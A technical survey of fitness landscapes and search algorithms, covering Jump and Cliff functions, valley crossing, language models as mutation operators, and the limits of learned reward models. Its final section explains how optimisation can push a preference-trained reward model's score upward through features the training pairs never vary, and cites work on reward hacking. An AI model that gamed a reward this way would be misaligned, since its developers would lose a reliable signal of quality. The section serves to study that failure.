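A function is strictly monotone if changing any 0 to a 1, with the other digits unchanged, always raises the score. These landscapes have no sign epistasis, so they are the easiest kind for a search that flips one digit at a time. Such a search never loses a correct digit and finishes in time of order $n \log n$, as on OneMax.

The (1+1) EA can take exponential time on strictly monotone functions if its mutation rate is too high. Suppose it flips each digit with probability $c/n$. Doerr, Jansen and colleagues proved in *Optimizing Monotone Functions Can Be Difficult* (2010) that it needs time of order $n \log n$ on every strictly monotone function if $c < 1$, but exponential time on some of them if $c > 33$. They later lowered the second threshold to 16. Johannes Lengler and Angelika Steger then found a simpler construction that forces exponential time from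 about $c = 2.13$, according to *A General Dichotomy of Evolutionary Algorithms on Monotone Functions* (2018). For the standard rate, $c = 1$, the worst-case time was still unknown when *Drift Analysis and Evolutionary Algorithms Revisited* (2016) appeared.

In Lengler and Steger's functions, a small set of digits, the "hot topic", counts for much more than the rest. The search accepts any mutation that improves this set, even if it damages other digits. Suppose that 25 of 100 digits are hot and that the other 75 are 67 ones and 8 zeros. The table shows how those 75 digits change on average when a mutation corrects exactly one hot digit and leaves the other 24 unchanged.

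| $c$ | Ones lost elsewhere | Ones gained elsewhere | Change in total ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 | +0.41 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 0.32 | −1.36 |

At $c = 4$, each such gain raises the score but moves the string further from the optimum. More of the other digits are ones than zeros, so random flips remove more ones than they add.

If the same digits stayed hot, the search would eventually correct them all and then repair the others. But the function makes a new set hot before then, and the new set includes digits the search has been damaging. The score never falls, yet the share of zeros stays above a fixed level for an exponentially long time.

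If $c < 1$, the number of ones tends to rise. A mutation that only turns ones into zeros lowers the score, so an improvement has to turn at least one zero into a one, and the same mutation flips fewer than one other digit on average.

### From worst cases to real landscapes

These results show that hard landscapes exist, but not how common they are in nature, which Kaznatcheev calls an open empirical question. In the steepest-ascent example, the effects of mutations must be finely tuned and grow exponentially from one end of the string to the other. On random NK landscapes, climbs are much shorter, and even Nowak and Krug's reluctant walks took only several times as many steps as there were digits.

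Kaznatcheev (2013) defends worst-case analysis by arguing that biologists have no good evidence for the random distributions they assume. The criticism is fair, but a worst case requires even more specific fitness values than a random model does.

Another objection is that evolution is undirected and imperfect, so theorems about algorithms may not apply to it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, which applies similar hardness results to the evolution of cognition, replies that it already treats evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection. This answers the objection about randomness, but the theorems concern methods that must work on every landscape, and evolution only has to work on the ones organisms face.

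Measured landscapes mostly look easy to climb. Simulated climbs to high peaks on the DHFR landscape took 5.6 steps on average. In *Predictability of Evolutionary Trajectories in Fitness Landscapes*, Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin (2011) found that experimental landscapes and ones from a protein-folding model were significantly smooth. Antibodies typically stop improving after six to eight DNA changes, but Kaznatcheev points out that nobody tested all their single mutants, so they may not have reached a peak. Small landscapes are also weak evidence that climbs are easy, because if a hard landscape has no reciprocal sign epistasis, any few sites taken from it will also have a single peak.

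The best biological evidence for very long climbs is the *E. coli* experiment, in which fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations. Kaznatcheev argues that gains on hard landscapes must shrink as a power law, not exponentially, and that long-term experiments show this pattern. But Reddy and Desai's model, described earlier, also produces power-law growth, without a specially constructed landscape. The bacteria may also have crossed small valleys between peaks, as Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper acknowledges.

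Population size also limits how many steps selection can take. In a population of a million, selection has little effect on gains much smaller than one part in a million. Even if every gain were one part in a million, 14 million steps would multiply fitness by about a million. Selection therefore can't drive a climb of $10^{15}$ steps, because the total gain would be absurdly large. But 14 million steps is far more than any experiment could observe. Richard Lenski, who started the *E. coli* experiment, estimated that as few as 100 beneficial point mutations took over in the first 20,000 generations. At that rate, 14 million would take 2.8 billion generations.

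## Ways across a valley

A search can sometimes get around a valley by drifting along equally fit candidates. Otherwise it has to jump to the far side, pass through worse candidates, or combine parts of several candidates. Researchers often compare these methods on the Jump benchmark, where a string with $k$ zeros can improve only by turning all of them into ones at once.

### Larger mutations

The (1+1) EA normally flips one digit on average, but on Jump it does best if it flips $k$ on average. Bambury and colleagues report that this speeds up the crossing by a factor of about $(k/e)^k$. But the user seldom knows $k$, and a high mutation rate slows the easy part of the climb. At $n = 100$, flipping five digits on average raises the wait for the last digit of OneMax from 270 evaluations to about 3,200.

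Heavy-tailed mutation draws a new mutation rate for every offspring. It picks a whole number $\alpha$ between 1 and $n/2$ with probability proportional to $\alpha^{-\beta}$, then flips each digit with probability $\alpha/n$. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $n = 100$, $\alpha$ is 1 in 43% of trials, so the fitness-level bound for an easy climb grows by a factor of at most 2.3. In about 4% of trials $\alpha$ is 5, which is frequent enough to help with a wide valley. The table gives the average number of evaluations needed to cross the Jump valley at $n = 100$.

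| Digits flipped | $k = 3$ | $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One on average | 2.65 million | 26 billion |
| Heavy-tailed, $\beta = 1.5$ | 1.7 million | 1.8 billion |
| $k$ on average | 710,000 | 420 million |
| Exactly $k$ | 162,000 | 75 million |

No random choice of digits can beat the last row, because only one of the $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of $k$ digits, or roughly $n^k/k!$, is right. For fixed $k$, $k!$ is constant, so the time remains of order $n^k$ whatever the mutation rate. This limit applies to blind changes, and the large steps a language model takes when it rewrites part of a program aren't blind.

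Heavy-tailed mutation also improves the worst case. According to Doerr, the (1+1) EA can need around $n^n$ evaluations on some functions, while the heavy-tailed version needs at most on the order of $n^\beta 2^n$ on any function. For $n = 100$, these worst cases are about $10^{200}$ and $10^{33}$ evaluations.

Another method, stagnation detection, flips more digits once smaller changes have failed for long enough. On Jump, it nearly matches the last row of the table, but it can waste time on valleys with many ways across. In the earlier example with 120 ways across, random three-digit flips would succeed after about 1,350 trials, but stagnation detection first spends more than 5,000 trials ruling out smaller changes.

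### Accepting worse candidates

The Metropolis algorithm flips one random digit at a time and always accepts the result if the score doesn't fall. If the score falls by $\delta$, it accepts with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where $T$ is called the temperature. Simulated annealing is the same procedure, except that the temperature changes over time, usually downwards.

A high temperature makes valleys easier to cross but peaks harder to climb. An algorithm that accepts one-point losses 5% of the time needs about 2,600 evaluations to correct the last digit of OneMax at $n = 100$, because it keeps making other correct digits wrong again. It needs about 140,000 evaluations if it accepts 10% of these losses, and about 400 million if it accepts 20%.

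Jump is therefore almost hopeless for Metropolis. In the version described earlier, with $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, the first step into the valley loses 195 points. A search that accepts one-point losses 10% of the time accepts that step with probability $10^{-195}$. Inside the valley, the score also rises back towards the local optimum. *How the Move Acceptance Hyper-Heuristic Copes With Local Optima* (Doerr and Lutzeyer, 2023) cites a proof that Metropolis takes exponential time on Jump at any temperature, and corrects the claim that this happens in nearly every run. The proof covers only runs that start with at least half zeros, so it shows only that the probability of taking exponential time is at least a constant.

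Their own paper studies a rule that accepts any change with a small fixed probability, however deep the valley. For a fixed $k$, this takes order $n^{2k-1}$ evaluations on Jump, compared with $n^k$ for the (1+1) EA. The search has to take $k-1$ losing steps. Each multiplies the number of evaluations by about $n$ for finding the right digit and by about $n$ again for accepting the loss. The final step up adds one more factor of $n$.

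The same rule does very well on Cliff, a function that rises like OneMax, drops once, and then rises again to the optimum. Accepting one loss in fitness is enough to get past the drop, and the rule reaches the optimum in time at most of order $n^3$, however wide the valley is.

Metropolis does much worse on Cliff. Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, prove that on most Cliff functions Metropolis, even at its best temperature, is slower than a (1+1) EA with a well-chosen mutation rate. In one of their experiments, with $n = 150$, the drop in fitness comes just after 142 ones. After accepting the drop, the search has 143 neighbours that lead back up and only seven that lead towards the optimum. Metropolis was clearly slower than the evolutionary algorithms at all three temperatures compared.

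Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues remove this bias in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (2017) by placing the valley on a narrow path, where each point has one neighbour ahead and one behind. The score falls by $d_1$ over $\ell_1$ steps, then rises by a larger amount $d_2$ over $\ell_2$ steps. The (1+1) EA has to jump over every point that scores less than the start, which takes order $n^{\ell^*}$ evaluations, where

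$$\ell^* = \ell_1 + \left\lceil \frac{d_1 \ell_2}{d_2} \right\rceil$$

Metropolis takes roughly $n e^{d_1/T}$ evaluations to cross the valley, if the temperature is low enough for it to climb the slopes. Its time therefore depends on the valley's depth, while the (1+1) EA's time depends on the valley's length.

Suppose $n = 10{,}000$ and the score falls by 5 points in five steps, then rises by 10 in five more. The (1+1) EA has to jump eight steps at once, which takes about $3 \times 10^{32}$ evaluations. Metropolis at $T = 1$ takes about 6.4 million. Doubling all the heights doesn't change the (1+1) EA's time, but it raises Metropolis's to about 550 million evaluations. Doubling the temperature as well brings this back to 6.4 million. Metropolis's time therefore depends on the valley's depth relative to the temperature, and Metropolis can use a high temperature only if the slopes it has to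 climb are steep enough.

Metropolis can also cross many such valleys in a row if each peak is higher than the last, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of valleys. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) finds that Metropolis also has an advantage on a problem with many local optima, each only two flips from a better string. A broad class of one-candidate searches that never accept a less fit string needs at least order $n^3$ evaluations there, and Metropolis is faster by a factor of roughly $n$.

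In each generation of comma selection, $\mu$ parents produce $\lambda$ offspring, and the best $\mu$ offspring replace all the parents, even if all the offspring are worse. In plus selection, the survivors are the best $\mu$ of the parents and offspring combined. Doerr proves in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?* (2021) that, for nearly all useful parameter settings, comma selection is no faster than plus selection on Jump, apart from lower-order terms.

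With many offspring, comma selection rarely loses its best string, because about 37% of offspring are copies of their parent. A parent with ten offspring fails to produce a copy only about 1% of the time. With too few offspring, the search loses good strings so often that it can't climb. An intermediate number of offspring helps on Cliff but not on Jump. With one parent and a carefully chosen number of offspring, comma selection solves a Cliff with a valley of width $n/3$ in about $n^{3.98}$ evaluations, but having slightly more or fewer offspring makes it much slower.

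### Crossover between candidates at the same peak

Two strings at the local optimum of Jump can have their zeros in different places, so that each has the ones the other lacks. Uniform crossover builds a child by taking each digit from either parent at random. If $k = 3$ and the parents share no zeros, they differ at six positions, and the child gets a one at all six with probability $1/2^6$, or 1 in 64. The (1+1) EA finds the all-ones string about once in 2.65 million trials.

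Keeping the parents different is difficult. At $n = 100$, two randomly chosen strings with three zeros each have no zeros in the same position 91% of the time, but a population soon fills with copies and near-copies of a few successful strings. If two parents share all but one of their zeros, crossover can supply only one missing digit, and mutation must supply the other $k-1$.

The known time bounds depend on how well the algorithm maintains diversity. Bambury and colleagues report a bound of order $n^{k-1} \log n$ for ordinary settings, which saves about one factor of $n$. Extra mechanisms that keep the population diverse reduce the time to order $n \log n + 4^k$, where $4^k$ is the expected number of crossovers needed between parents that share no zeros.

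Crossover can also help a search that keeps only one string. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (Antipov and Doerr, 2020) studies an algorithm that makes $\lambda$ heavily mutated copies, picks the best, and crosses it with the original $\lambda$ times. At $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, a typical mutation flips about 17 digits. A copy that changes all three zeros to ones also changes about 14 ones to zeros, but it still scores higher than copies with the same number of flips that corrected fewer zeros. Crossover with the original can then keep the three corrections and restore the lost ones.

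This splits one very unlikely event into two less unlikely ones, with selection in between. The total time is about $n^{(k+1)/2}$ for fixed $k$, so it is about $n^3$ instead of $n^5$ when $k = 5$. The best settings depend on $k$, but drawing them from heavy-tailed distributions increases the time by at most a factor of order $n \log n$.

### Learning where to sample

The compact genetic algorithm stores the probability that each digit is 1, initially 1/2, instead of keeping a candidate string. Each round, it uses these probabilities to sample two strings. Wherever the strings differ, it moves the digit's probability by $1/\mu$ towards the value in the better string, so a larger $\mu$ means slower learning. It keeps every probability between $1/n$ and $1-1/n$.

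An algorithm that samples strings using a probability for each digit can cross a valley because its samples vary widely. If each of 100 digits has a 95% chance of being a one, the average sample has five zeros, but about one in 170 has none. A (1+1) EA holding a string with five zeros would need billions of trials to correct them all at once. If $k = 3$, strings with one or two zeros are in the valley, and about 11% of samples are of this kind. They usually lose their comparisons, which shifts the probabilities towards zeros, but most comparisons still shift the probabilities towards ones.

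In *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions*, Doerr (2019) proves that the cGA solves Jump in order $n \log n$ evaluations with high probability if $k < \frac{1}{20}\ln n$ and $\mu$ is of order $\sqrt{n}\log n$. The cGA takes the same order of time on OneMax, so a valley this narrow adds at most a constant factor. However, even $k = 2$ satisfies the condition only when $n$ exceeds about $2 \times 10^{17}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for strings of practical length. For wide valleys, Doerr and Lutzeyer cite evidence that the cGA takes exponential time on a Cliff of width $n/3$.

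### Islands that share their results slowly

An island model runs several searches, called islands, in parallel. It occasionally copies each island's string to the neighbouring islands, where the copy replaces the current string if it is at least as good. Frahnow and Kötzing test this on the fork described earlier, where the trap and the optimum are each $r$ flips from the string of all ones.

A single (1+1) EA takes order $n^{2r}$ evaluations on average, because half of its runs fall into the trap and then have to flip $2r$ particular digits at once to escape. If every island can send strings to every other, the first island to find the trap can spread it to all the rest. On a ring, each exchange spreads the trap only to neighbouring islands, so distant islands still have time to find the optimum, which then spreads round the ring and replaces the trap.

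With the best settings, the time until every island has the optimum is of order $n^{1.5r}$ when all islands are connected and at most of order $n^r (\log n)^2$ on the ring. Frahnow and Kötzing use this measure because a search with several forks in a row would otherwise lose some islands at each fork. For a series of forks, they prove bounds for a single (1+1) EA and for isolated islands, but leave islands that exchange strings to future work.

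### Stochastic tunnelling in large populations

A large biological population can cross a valley by stochastic tunnelling, without ever becoming less fit as a whole. Suppose mutation A is harmful alone but beneficial together with mutation B. A few individuals carry A at any time, and one of them may acquire B before selection removes its lineage. The double mutant can then spread through the population even though A alone never became common.

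If each mutation occurs at rate $u$, a population of $M$ individuals produces $Mu$ new carriers of A per generation. If A reduces fitness by a fraction $s$, each of these leaves a total of about $1/s$ carriers, summed over all generations, before its lineage dies out. Each carrier acquires B with probability $u$, and the double mutant takes over with probability $p$. The average wait in generations is therefore about

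$$\frac{s}{M u^2 p}$$

Doubling the population halves the expected wait for a crossing, and doubling the mutation rate cuts it to a quarter. Each additional harmful mutation required multiplies the wait by about $s/u$. The formula assumes that $s$ is well above $\sqrt{up}$, because lineages with less harmful mutations can last much longer by chance.

In a small population, A can instead take over by chance and B can follow later. The table compares the waiting times for $u = 10^{-7}$, $s = 1\%$ and a double mutant with a 5% advantage.

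| Population | Faster route | Average wait (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A takes over by chance | 40 million |
| 1,000 | tunnelling | 10 billion |
| 100 million | tunnelling | 100,000 |

The population of 1,000 takes longest to cross the valley because it is too large for a harmful mutation to take over by chance and too small to produce many double mutants.

### Starting again

Restarting works well if a reasonable share of climbs end at a good peak. In the simulated DHFR climbs, 76.5% reached a high peak, so finding one would take about 1.3 climbs on average. Restarts also handle one fork easily, but ten in a row would require about 1,000 climbs. *Introducing Elitist Black-Box Models* (2015) constructs a class of functions that local search with random restarts solves using on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations, while a search that always keeps its best string takes exponential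 time.

Restarting is almost useless on Jump because, as Doerr points out, a hill climb reaches the local optimum from every string except the global optimum and its $n$ neighbours. At $n = 100$, the probability that a random start avoids the local optimum is at most $8 \times 10^{-29}$.

| Mechanism | Barrier it crosses | Time on Jump, fixed $k$ | When restarting is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed mutation | narrow valley of any depth | order $n^k$ | many starting points lead past the valley |
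| Metropolis | long, shallow valley with few ways back | exponential in $n$ | few valleys in a row |
| Comma selection | a single drop, with careful tuning | order $n^k$ | many starting points avoid the drop |
| Crossover | gaps that different candidates can fill for each other | order $n^{k-1}\log n$ or less | single climbs often fill every gap |
| Compact genetic algorithm | narrow valley on a clear overall slope | order $n \log n$ for very small $k$ | many starting points lead past the valley |
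| Islands on a ring | a choice between a trap and the optimum | not analysed | only a few such choices |
| Stochastic tunnelling | one or two harmful intermediates | not applicable | new populations often take another route |

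## Language models as mutation operators

A language model can serve as the mutation operator in a stepwise search by taking a program and writing a changed version, often with several related edits at once. Making these edits together can get the search past a point where a simpler operator would be stuck, because whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on the operator as well as on the scores.

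### One operator, one landscape

The computer scientist Terry Jones stated this principle in 1995 as "one operator, one landscape". In his model, a search that uses both mutation and crossover moves on two landscapes, even if it scores every candidate with the same function. *One Operator, One Landscape* also separates a landscape from the rule for moving across it, so steepest ascent and random ascent can share a landscape, but single flips and double flips define different ones. Peter Stadler similarly notes that ruggedness depends on both the fitness function and the geometry that the search process gives to the space.

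The Jump function shows how much the operator matters. The table compares three operators on it for $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, where an operator has to correct all three zeros in a string with 97 ones at once.

| Mutation operator | Local optima besides the global one | Chance that a string with 97 ones improves in one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one digit | 161,700 | 0 |
| Flip one, two or three digits, with every set equally likely | 0 | 1 in 166,750 |
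| Flip each digit with probability 1/100 | 0 | 1 in 2.65 million |

The local optima disappear once the operator can flip three digits at once. The operator in the last row can turn any string into any other, so by the strict definition it has no local optima on any function. Yet it takes longer to cross this valley than the operator in the row above. When an operator can reach every candidate, the useful measure of difficulty is the chance of an improvement per trial, not the number of peaks.

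The rearranged genetic codes described earlier are a biological example. They change which proteins are one mutation apart, and therefore the number of peaks, without changing any protein's fitness.

### A neighbourhood made of probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random using probabilities it calculates from the preceding text. The same parent can therefore produce many different offspring, some far more likely than others. A probability distribution $q(y \mid x, c)$ takes the place of the neighbourhood. It gives the probability that parent $x$ produces offspring $y$, where $c$ is everything else in the prompt, such as the instructions, the scores of earlier programs and any error messages.

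Almost any program has some probability of appearing, however small. Nearly every program below the global optimum therefore has a better "neighbour", and the usual idea of a peak breaks down. What we need instead is the total probability of all the better offspring:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y:\, f(y) > f(x)} q(y \mid x, c)$$

If $c$ stays the same, the average wait for an improvement is $1/p(x)$ trials. When $p$ is 1 in 50, the search soon finds an improvement. A program where $p$ is 1 in 10 million is a peak in practice, because few searches can run that many trials.

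A developer can't list all the possible offspring and has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 300 offspring in a row fail to beat their parent, $p$ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. It could still be 0.5%, or one improvement every 200 trials on average. A flat score curve over a few hundred trials is therefore weak evidence of a peak.

A language model's changes also need not be symmetric, unlike random bit flips, which are as likely to turn $x$ into $y$ as $y$ into $x$. For example, a model might correct a misspelt variable name nearly every time but hardly ever introduce the misspelling. Repeated changes can therefore drift towards some programs and away from others, even without selection.

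A new instruction or a list of past scores in the prompt also changes which offspring are likely, so it changes the landscape without changing any program's score. The prompt can include more than one parent, as in *Language Model Crossover* (2023), where the model writes a program that can draw on all of them. With a single parent, the same method acts as simple mutation.

### From random edits to informed ones

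*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of search as an improvement on genetic programming, the older method of evolving programs. Genetic programming changes code at random, and even a small change often drastically alters what a program does. Lehman and colleagues instead used a model trained on edits from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and attach a short message to each change. Given a file and a message, the model predicts the edit.

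They tested the model on a short function that adds four binary digits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, four that each gave a variable the wrong name and a fifth that changed the two to a three. A single mutation had to fix all the bugs present. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model did fix all five, and its success rate dropped only when the fifth bug, which was of a different kind, was added.

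For random mutation, this task resembles the valley in Jump, because the probabilities of the separate corrections multiply. When the language model corrects one of the four misnamed variables, it is likely to make the same correction to the others, so the four errors are close to being one mistake. This advantage presumably depends on the model having learned how the changes are related. If a valley requires several changes with no recognisable connection, crossing it may be nearly as hard for a language model as for random mutation.

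In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that built simulated walking robots from masses and springs. Each program's score was the distance its robot travelled. The search kept a grid of 1,728 cells, one for each combination of height, width and mass. It repeatedly picked an occupied cell, had the model edit the program there, and placed the new program in the cell that matched its robot. The new program stayed only if that cell was empty or held a program with a lower score. A program could therefore score lower than its parent and still survive if its robot had a new shape.

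Each run tested about a million programs. Lehman and colleagues then trained the model further on edits that earlier runs had accepted, which greatly improved the results. In Jones's terms, the extra training created a new landscape, with the same programs and scores but different probabilities of moving between them.

### The FunSearch procedure

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to open problems in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop with these steps:

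1. The user writes an evaluator and a program with one function left open. One of their problems asks for the largest "cap set", a set of vectors in which no three lie on a line. The fixed part of the program adds vectors one at a time, and the open function decides which to try first.
2. The system uses an island model. It picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
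3. It puts both versions of the open function into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, and numbers them 0 and 1. The prompt ends with the first line of version 2.
4. The model writes the rest of version 2.
5. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs. It discards programs that fail to run, exceed the time or memory limit, or produce invalid output. The others join the island with their scores.
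6. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands. It restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

Several of these choices raise the probability of improvement. The numbering makes the prompt look like a series of improving versions, so a better program is a natural continuation. The fixed part keeps the model from breaking code that already works, but it also rules out solutions that need a different overall design. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two parents in the prompt worked better than one, and that adding more helped little.

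Their description of a stuck island also fits the probabilistic idea of a peak. They write that most of its programs are "not easily mutated and combined into stronger programs", which leaves room for a stronger program to appear. Results varied widely between runs. Only 4 of 140 found the largest cap set seen in any run in eight dimensions, which had 512 vectors and beat the previous record of 496.

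### Maps made from parents and offspring

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, tried to map the landscapes of such searches. They recorded the programs each search generated and linked every program to the parent programs in its prompt. The study covered six language models and six tasks, with up to 2,000 programs per run. In four tasks, the models wrote rules for packing or routing problems. In the other two, they wrote a controller for a simulated car and a formula describing bacterial growth.

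Liu and colleagues describe the landscapes as rugged, with many local optima of similar quality. They also found no "funnel", meaning that good programs did not gather around a single best region. In most of the packing and routing tasks, about 80% of the programs scored within the best fifth of the range. In the bacterial growth task, 98% were far from the best, which they attribute to small changes in a formula often having large effects on its predictions. Most car controllers performed badly, a few performed very well, and hardly any fell in between, so a search on that task gets little guidance from partial progress.

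These maps contain only the programs that a search visited. A program looks like a local optimum if all its recorded relatives score worse, but one more sample from the same prompt might have scored better. The records are also sparse, with programs in one routing task averaging between 2.2 and 4.8 links, depending on the model. Even if every score were random, a program with three links would have a 1 in 4 chance of beating all three relatives. The incomplete TetR landscape had a milder form of this problem.

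The 80% figure likewise reflects where the searches went, since a search that selects good parents will collect good programs. It also depends on the worst program found. The range runs from the best score to the worst, so a single very low-scoring program can put almost all the others in the best fifth. The landscapes may well be rugged, since many different rules can solve a packing problem about equally well. But Liu and colleagues rely mainly on plots of the graphs, which can't show how many of the apparent peaks would remain if the model produced more offspring from each program.

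### Mutation without selection

Another way to study the operator is to remove the scores. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. The programs controlled an agent in a grid world and were written in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?". Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs and the different structures that each chain of mutations visited. They treated two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as which way the agent turns.

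Most chains kept returning to the same few structures. In the largest experiment, a small Gemini model ran 150 chains, using 50 instructions and three starting programs, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20 structures. Gurkan and colleagues also ran classical subtree mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a new random part. Those chains visited about 143 structures on average, so the small language can express far more structures than the model used.

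The wording of the instruction had a large effect. The table gives averages over 30 chains for each of four instructions, with subtree mutation for comparison.

| Instruction or operator | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
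| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Subtree mutation | 270 | 143 |

Some of this happens because the model follows its instruction. A model that makes only small changes may never alter the structure, and the most exploratory instruction gave about as much variety as subtree mutation. But small changes can produce many different programs. The structure of one example program in the study allows 9,216 combinations of commands, tests and directions, whereas the chains with the "small mutation" instruction visited only 52 programs on average. The model often undid its own changes, and one chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. It is hard to predict which instructions will cause this, because similar wordings sometimes gave very different results.

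Variety differed as much between models as between instructions. Among the seven models that Gurkan and colleagues compared, Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 301 programs and 225 structures. The two models tested with and without reasoning both produced more variety with it. However, each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

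This matters most on a neutral network, because the waiting-time formula given earlier assumes that the search spreads quickly over the whole network. Even if the network is well connected, a language model that keeps returning to the same ten structures can take a very long time to find an exit from another one.

The study does not show that subtree mutation is the better operator. Gurkan and colleagues never ran the programs, so many of the 143 structures may have been useless. They also used a language much rarer in training data than Python, and models may vary Python programs more freely.

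### Refinement and structural change

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restored selection and tested which models improve solutions most. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, and on each task every model started from the same population. The tasks were finding short routes through cities, improving prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing packing rules. Each run produced about 300 candidates.

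Models that solved the tasks well without search also tended to do well with it, but there were large exceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 53.3 without search and 77.4 after it. The smaller Mistral-24B-Instruct rose from 42.8 to 81.6, the best final result of the 15 models.

The best predictor of success was how often a run beat its own best score so far. It explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as performance without search did. Novelty, measured as the distance between a candidate and the most similar earlier one, explained almost none of the variation.

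The first of these findings is partly true by definition. All runs on a task started from the same population, so a run that improved more often would usually finish higher. The share of valid offspring that beat their own parents, which estimates the average of $p(x)$ over a run, is more informative, and it also strongly predicted the final score. Models that made larger changes did worse on average, but the difference disappeared once Zhang and colleagues accounted for how often the changes succeeded. Large changes therefore seem to hurt mainly because they are less likely to be improvements.

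Zhang and colleagues also tested whether frequent improvements cause better results. They replaced some of a model's offspring with offspring from another model that had similar ability without search but improved on parents less often. On 60-city routes and packing rules, results got steadily worse as the share of replacements grew. On prompts, the effect was weaker and less consistent. This experiment is better evidence of causation than the correlations, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model may have differed in other ways.

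Zhang and colleagues found that novelty did not predict success, but the repetition that Gurkan and colleagues found could still be harmful, because the two studies measured different kinds of variety. Zhang and colleagues compared routes, the meaning of prompts, and the behaviour of equations and packing rules. Changing one constant can make a program behave very differently without changing its structure, and a completely rewritten program can behave exactly as before. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novelty did make a new best score more likely when the current candidates were already close together.

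The length of the search also affects which model works best. Suppose a model improves a program by refinement, such as adjusting constants and conditions, in 5% of trials, but each structure allows only 20 such improvements, and 0.1% of trials produce a better structure. In 300 trials, the model makes about 15 refinements and will probably not find a better structure, so a search this short favors the model that refines best. After about 400 trials, the refinements run out, and each further gain requires a new structure, which takes about 1,000 trials to find. If the model returns to old structures so often that only 1 trial in 100,000 produces a better one, the search is practically stuck.

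Runs of 300 candidates therefore favour refinement, while FunSearch, which used about a million samples, had much more opportunity to exhaust the available refinements. The robot experiment had a structural bottleneck. Runs that started from a simple square robot could produce heavy robots only after the program acquired loops or functions that called other functions, which happened slowly in some runs.

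Neither study shows how often a scored search stalls because the model repeats itself. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection would push a model away from the structures it produces most often. Zhang and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so their ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Gurkan and colleagues used newer models, but most were small, and the one that explored most widely used reasoning. Larger reasoning models may therefore repeat themselves less, though Gurkan and colleagues did not test whether the extra variety leads to better programs.

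## Whether the score of a learned reward model can rise without limit

When a search uses a language model to write variants of an essay, summary or chat reply, it often scores them with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. How high the search can push the score depends partly on the reward model's architecture and partly on what those choices leave undetermined.

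### How comparisons produce a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, they replace the part that predicts the next token with a linear map. This map takes the final hidden state, which is the list of numbers the network computes at the last token, and outputs a single number, the score.

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response $y^+$ that someone preferred and a response $y^-$ that they rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability that a person prefers $y^+$:

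$$p = \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the average of $-\ln p$, the loss, as small as possible.

| Score gap | Probability of preferring $y^+$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 1,000 to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 7 therefore means nothing without another score to compare it with.

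The loss also never reaches zero. If the network already ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap between the two scores still lowers the loss. Disagreement between people can limit the gap. If 70% prefer the first response, the best gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. But if the data contain only one person's verdict on each pair, the loss doesn't limit the gap. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes probabilities drifting to 100% as a common failure, and adds a penalty that makes the best gap finite.

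Comparisons also provide no information about features that don't differ within pairs. Suppose a reward model gives two points for each correct fact and $w$ points for each exclamation mark. If the two responses in every training pair have equally many exclamation marks, those points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the loss is the same for any $w$. If $w$ is 0.1, a reply with 1,000 exclamation marks gains 100 points. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this idea in a mathematical model where the learned score is wrong only in directions that the training data don't cover. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards regions that the training data cover thinly.

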